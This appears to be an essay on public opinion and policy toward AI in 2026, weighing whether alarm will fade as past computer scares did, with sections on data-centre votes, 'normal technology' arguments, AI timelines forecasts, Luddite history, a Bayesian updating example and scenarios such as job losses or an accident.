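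White (2026) calculates in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. But most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, and the AI groups wanted different things. Public First's network, for example, helped a Democrat win a House seat in Colorado. The results suggest that money could not make voters like the industry. However, political money mostly buys influence over officials after an election, and that effect had yet to be tested.

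AI was therefore a weak reason to choose a candidate in 2026, but it was a strong reason to vote for or against a data center. Similarly, Californians in 1974 thought much less about the privacy of records than about crime, yet Congress passed the Privacy Act that year.

### Public pressure, insiders and national security

Public opposition changed policy on data centres. Besides the ballot measures, governors changed position as opinion soured, according to ABC News' *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026). Mamo gave the examples of Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won. Both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

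Public opinion probably had less influence on how the federal government treated the most advanced models. The June order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models came before the September warnings, in a year when Pew's measure of concern about AI was nearly flat. The government acted through export controls, which exist to protect national security. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted another model because it was so good at hacking. This evidence suggests that security officials were responsible, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork.

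In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction drew a surge of attention to AI, and the White House accord followed on the 29th. Answers to repeated poll questions changed little that month, so if anything influenced the White House, it was more likely these warnings from company staff, and the attention they attracted, than a change in public opinion. However, the accord would have taken some time to negotiate, and negotiations may have begun before Coxon resigned.

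Rivalry with China has pushed policy both toward and away from restrictions. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so public reaction to chatbots can't have been the cause. The rivalry is also the main argument against restricting American companies. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hold companies back in a race with foreign adversaries.

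Congress had been less willing to stop the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have blocked state AI laws for up to ten years, after governors and child-safety campaigners from both parties objected. The states that elected critics of data centres in 2026 can therefore still regulate, and Levy reports that analysts expect them to, even if Trump stalls a federal crackdown.

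## Arguments that advanced AI will or will not follow the pattern

After most earlier computer scares, public alarm faded while computers kept spreading. Whether this happens again with more advanced AI depends partly on how soon it changes ordinary life, and well-informed people disagree by decades about when that will happen. On 10 November 2026 one group of researchers wrote that human institutions would set the pace of change, and another forecast that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

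### Slow adoption

The fullest case for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They think its effects could be enormous but expect them to take decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to adopt the products, and organisations have to change how they work. Each step can only go so fast, so a laboratory breakthrough does little to speed up the others. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the consequences of not modernising it have become obvious.

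Factories took about forty years to get much out of electricity. Owners began by replacing a steam engine with one large motor, which changed little. Productivity rose only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Narayanan compares AI to factory electrification in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. He cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI doubled people's speed for 2% of their hours, they would produce about 2% more.

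The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) makes a similar argument about employment. The economist Robert Gordon found that since 1300, output per person in the most advanced economy of the day had never grown faster than about 2.5% a year. The Economist infers from this that new technology has never destroyed jobs very quickly either. In the mid-twentieth century, jobs at times shifted between industries and occupations more than twice as fast as they do now, and many people remember those years for rising wages.

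New kinds of work replaced the old ones. IWB Blog's *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse* (2026) cites research by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in occupations introduced since 1940. But since 1980, most of this new work has been in professional and technical jobs or in low-paid services. This record is less reassuring if AI turns out to be good at professional work.

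Schlott writes in the title of the Cato commentary that history "reminds us that tech makes lives better, not worse". Like the arguments about jobs, this is a claim about what machines do. People would have to respond mainly to AI's effects on their own lives for it to imply that alarm will fade, but in 2026 many responded to news and building plans. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly while institutions adapt slowly. In that case the public could hear alarming news about AI for decades before much changed at work. Alarm about a "normal" technology might therefore last much longer than the automation scare, which faded within about four years.

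The historian Ada Palmer goes further and denies that AI is a separate case. In an interview quoted by Raven in *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, Palmer describes the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI as a single revolution that keeps having new effects, as the printing press did. This view weakens the statistical argument, although it sounds like support for continuity. If every scare since 1946 belongs to one episode, the record contains one case instead of four or five, and that case isn't over. Even if we counted it as a case in which alarm faded, the formula used earlier would give only a 67% chance that alarm will fade next time.

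### Machines that no longer fall short

In 2024 the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman laughed at ChatGPT for failing to count the r's in "strawberry". In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he writes that he changed his mind because critics had spent years wrongly predicting that AI would stop improving, while a small group whose warnings sounded absurd had repeatedly been right.

Office computers in the 1950s and expert systems in the 1980s disappointed people because they did less than their makers had promised. If AI does everything its makers promise, people will not lose interest in it for that reason. AI systems now finish long software tasks and prove major theorems. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, that proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third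 day.

But the people who lost interest in those machines were buyers and funders, and historians dispute whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s at all. The public's fear of automation faded as unemployment fell, even though computers were improving and becoming more common. More capable machines therefore don't break the pattern unless people also notice what the machines do.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects them to have little choice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have been. They now think that 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI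 researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Their different methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028 for the AI researcher, but most of these methods depend on very recent trends. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November was less than 4%. A model that was so wrong about the present may also be wrong about 2027, in either direction.

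Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is close to doing research by itself. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is improving much faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as proofs. AI can speed up a laboratory a great deal while people still choose the questions, so their argument doesn't refute Lifland and colleagues.

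Forecasters who are right about the technology can also be wrong about how the public will react. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, wrote a prediction of what 2026 would be like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. They add that most observers were surprised when AI companions harmed some people, and that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened by 2025. Bregman's argument from track records is therefore good evidence about what AI will be able to do, but weak evidence about how people will react.

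Narayanan and Kapoor were asked in 2025 what 2027 would look like, and they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". They say a breakthrough in capabilities should not count against them, because their claim is about effects. Their claim would clearly fail if AI took over most office work by the end of 2028. If AI instead replaced the researchers in a few laboratories and other offices barely changed, both sides would have been right so far, and most of the public might not have noticed.

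### Opposition as a defence of interests

The journalist Brian Merchant rejects the idea that people who opposed machines were panicking. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), he argues that the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, objected to owners using machines to cut their wages, not to technology itself. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" in 1952. In *Get with the times*, a piece for the American broadcaster NPR, Bowman (2026) also describes the Luddites as less backward-looking than their name now suggests.

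The handweavers had good reason to fear machines. According to Knowable Magazine, one power loom could make more cotton cloth than 10 to 20 people weaving at home, and the new factories created relatively few jobs. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he changed his mind and wrote that workers were right to think machinery often harmed them.

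The Economist is less convinced that machines explain the unrest. It attributes much of the hardship to war and tariffs on imported grain, and notes that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860. Riots were also less frequent in the early 1800s, when wages were stagnant, than later in the century, when wages were growing strongly. But the growth in total employment did little to help weavers. If riots became more common as wages rose, opposition may depend less on how much people suffer than on whether they can organise.

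On Merchant's view, opposition to machines can fade because opponents are defeated or because they are compensated. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, who lost. The Pacific longshoremen accepted machines in 1960 because employers paid them to. A count of past scares would miss this difference and record both cases as opposition that faded. If interests drive opposition, opposition to AI should last as long as large groups expect to lose from it and have some way to resist, even if they like using chatbots.

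The theory that people are defending their interests explains strikes and votes against data centres better than a theory of panic does. Even Boran, who expects the alarm about AI to pass, calls the fear of losing work reasonable and cites an Irish survey in which 71% were worried about their jobs. The theory explains less well the unease that Robert Lee found in 1963, which came from the idea that machines could think. People who fear extinction are also defending an interest, but if every fear counts as defending an interest, no evidence could show that the theory is wrong.

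People may also oppose a technology they regard as ordinary. In November 2026 the education writer Audrey Watters gave a talk called *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

### Whether people now underestimate AI

In 1963, anyone who thought computers had no limits was wrong. AI can now do so much that people may more often underestimate it. For example, only a third of Americans in YouGov's July 2026 poll thought AI was better than people at complex reasoning, though by then it often was.

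One likely reason is that few people have seen the best models at work. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, had hardly any users nearly a year after their release. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically. Companies also keep some of their strongest systems to themselves, including the model behind the quantum proof.

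People may still trust AI too much in everyday use. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,501 American adults, in which more than a quarter said that in the past week they had acted on an AI answer without checking it. About as many had used AI for medical information. This is only weak evidence of a mistake, because acting on an unchecked answer is sensible when little depends on it. But the same person can easily trust AI too much in one area and underestimate it in another, for example by believing a chatbot's false medical claim while doubting that AI can prove a new theorem.

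The public's forecasts also look better than they once did. In 2018, Americans gave about even odds that machines would outdo the typical person at almost all work by 2028, decades sooner than AI researchers expected. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% estimate is for AI that beats top experts, which is harder, so the public may have been closer than the researchers. This could be luck, because people who have no idea often answer near 50%.

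One in five Americans told the Sentience Institute that some existing AI was sentient. Improvements in AI alone do not make that belief correct, because a machine can become much better at reasoning without becoming conscious.

People probably now underestimate what the best AI systems can do more often than they overestimate it, though they may still be more likely to overestimate how reliable or conscious AI is. A survey could test this by asking people which tasks on a list current AI can and cannot do, and counting the mistakes in each direction. If people do underestimate AI, new abilities will keep surprising them, so alarm is likely to return in bursts instead of fading for good. But they could also become complacent, because people who think AI is weak have little reason to watch what it does.

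### An example of updating

Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a forecast. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose we start out 80% sure that the old pattern will hold, meaning that alarm about AI will fade within several years while its use spreads. Then we learn that approval of AI has fallen while use has risen. We judge that this had a probability of 0.2 if the pattern holds and 0.6 if it doesn't. The new estimate is

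(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28, or 57%.

The evidence is three times as likely if the pattern fails as if it holds, so it cuts the odds that the pattern will hold from 4:1 to 4:3. The pattern is still slightly more likely to hold than to fail.

The weakest number is the 0.2. It assumes that people normally come to approve of a technology as they use it, but Americans also became less hopeful about AI between 1987 and 2015, while computers and the internet spread. If falling approval is common even when alarm fades, the evidence tells us much less:

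| Starting estimate | Probability of the evidence if the pattern holds | If it does not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 77% |
| 67% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |

The last row starts from the estimate for a single past case, as Palmer's view would suggest. It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. The Pew and Quinnipiac polls both measure the mood of the same public, so someone who treated them as independent would mistakenly apply the first row's probabilities twice and get 31%.

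### Four possible events

A single probability also doesn't show how much the reaction will depend on what happens next. Each of the following events has at least a rough precedent. The thresholds are arbitrary, but they make it possible to show that a forecast was wrong.

| Event | Closest precedent | Sign that the reaction is similar |
|---|---|---|
| Visible job losses | The automation scare of 1958–61 | Over half of workers fear for their own jobs during a recession, and the share falls within two years of unemployment starting to fall |
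| A market fall | The crash in internet shares, 2000–02 | Chatbot use is no lower a year later |
| A serious accident | The Cruise robotaxi accident of 2023 | Officials stop one company within a month, while its competitors carry on |
| Quiet absorption into daily life | Automation after 1966 | Fewer than 1% call AI the country's most important problem for a whole year, while use keeps growing |

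If jobs were lost, people would probably blame AI before anyone could show that it was responsible, as officials did with automation in 1961. The Economist expects any disruption from AI to show up in a recession, since almost all of America's losses of routine jobs came during downturns. It suggests that the signs of AI being the cause would be output per person growing faster than 2.5% a year, together with weak wage growth and a jump in profits. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* points out that the data so far fit either an ordinary transition or the early stages of something far more disruptive.

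Alarm could spread faster than it did in 1961, because most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and can name the companies that make it. But people could still become more afraid for their own jobs. In one survey that The Economist cites, the average person sees a 22% chance of losing their job within five years. This is higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09, but is only about 5% a year. Governments would probably turn first to retraining and income support, as they did in the 1960s.

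A market crash would hurt investors first. When internet shares crashed after March 2000, people kept using the internet, and the share of American households with a connection rose from about 42% in August 2000 to about 50% a year later. Congress responded to the accounting scandals that followed by passing a law on company accounts rather than the internet. After an AI crash, many commentators would probably call the technology a failure and coverage would fall, but most users would carry on. This could produce complacency, as happened after 1987. The precedent would be less useful if the crash caused a deep recession, because people would also be reacting to lost jobs.

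Public opposition might also contribute to a fall. Linford's newsletter reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost about $1.8 trillion in value after the data-centre votes of November 2026. The timing alone doesn't show that the votes caused the loss.

The reaction to an accident would depend on how many people it hurt and whether they could identify who was responsible. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and General Motors abandoned the business the following year. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept expanding. An accident with one AI model would probably have a similar result, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could make a company withdraw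 its models.

The history of computers has no precedent for an AI accident that kills many people, but nuclear power offers a rough guide. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which caused no known deaths, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years, though they had already been cancelling reactors before it. Stopping AI this way would be harder, because millions of people already use it and developers in other countries could continue. If officials restricted every developer of advanced models after an accident, nuclear power would be a better precedent than computers.

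The public may already be quietly absorbing AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work and about four in ten adults used them to search for information, while majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. People can tell pollsters this for years without acting on it. Officials might stop paying attention long before the public stops worrying, as happened after the Privacy Act.

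Absorption into ordinary software would also make AI use harder to measure. In the 1990s companies sold products based on AI research without calling them AI, and people may stop noticing the AI in the software they use. Surveys could then show use levelling off while it was still growing. The share of working hours in which people use AI would be a better measure than the number of users, if researchers ask about specific tasks instead of "AI".
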